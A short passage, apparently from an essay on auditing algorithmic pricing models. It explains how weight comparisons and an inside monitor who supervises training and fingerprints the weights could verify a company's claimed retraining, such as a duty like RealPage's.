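The test for copied weights can also help check a company's claim to have retrained a model from scratch. If the new weights are related to the old ones, the company adjusted the old model instead. If they are unrelated, the company started again, but it might have used the same prohibited data. An outsider therefore can't confirm that a company has met a retraining duty like RealPage's.

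For a small pricing model, a monitor inside the company with enough access could verify the training data by checking the dates and sources of the records, fixing the dataset, choosing the random starting point and supervising the training run. The monitor could then take a fingerprint of the finished weights and check from time to time that the company was still using them. Forging would not be a problem, because the monitor would have seen the training data and would not need to infer it from the weights or a log.
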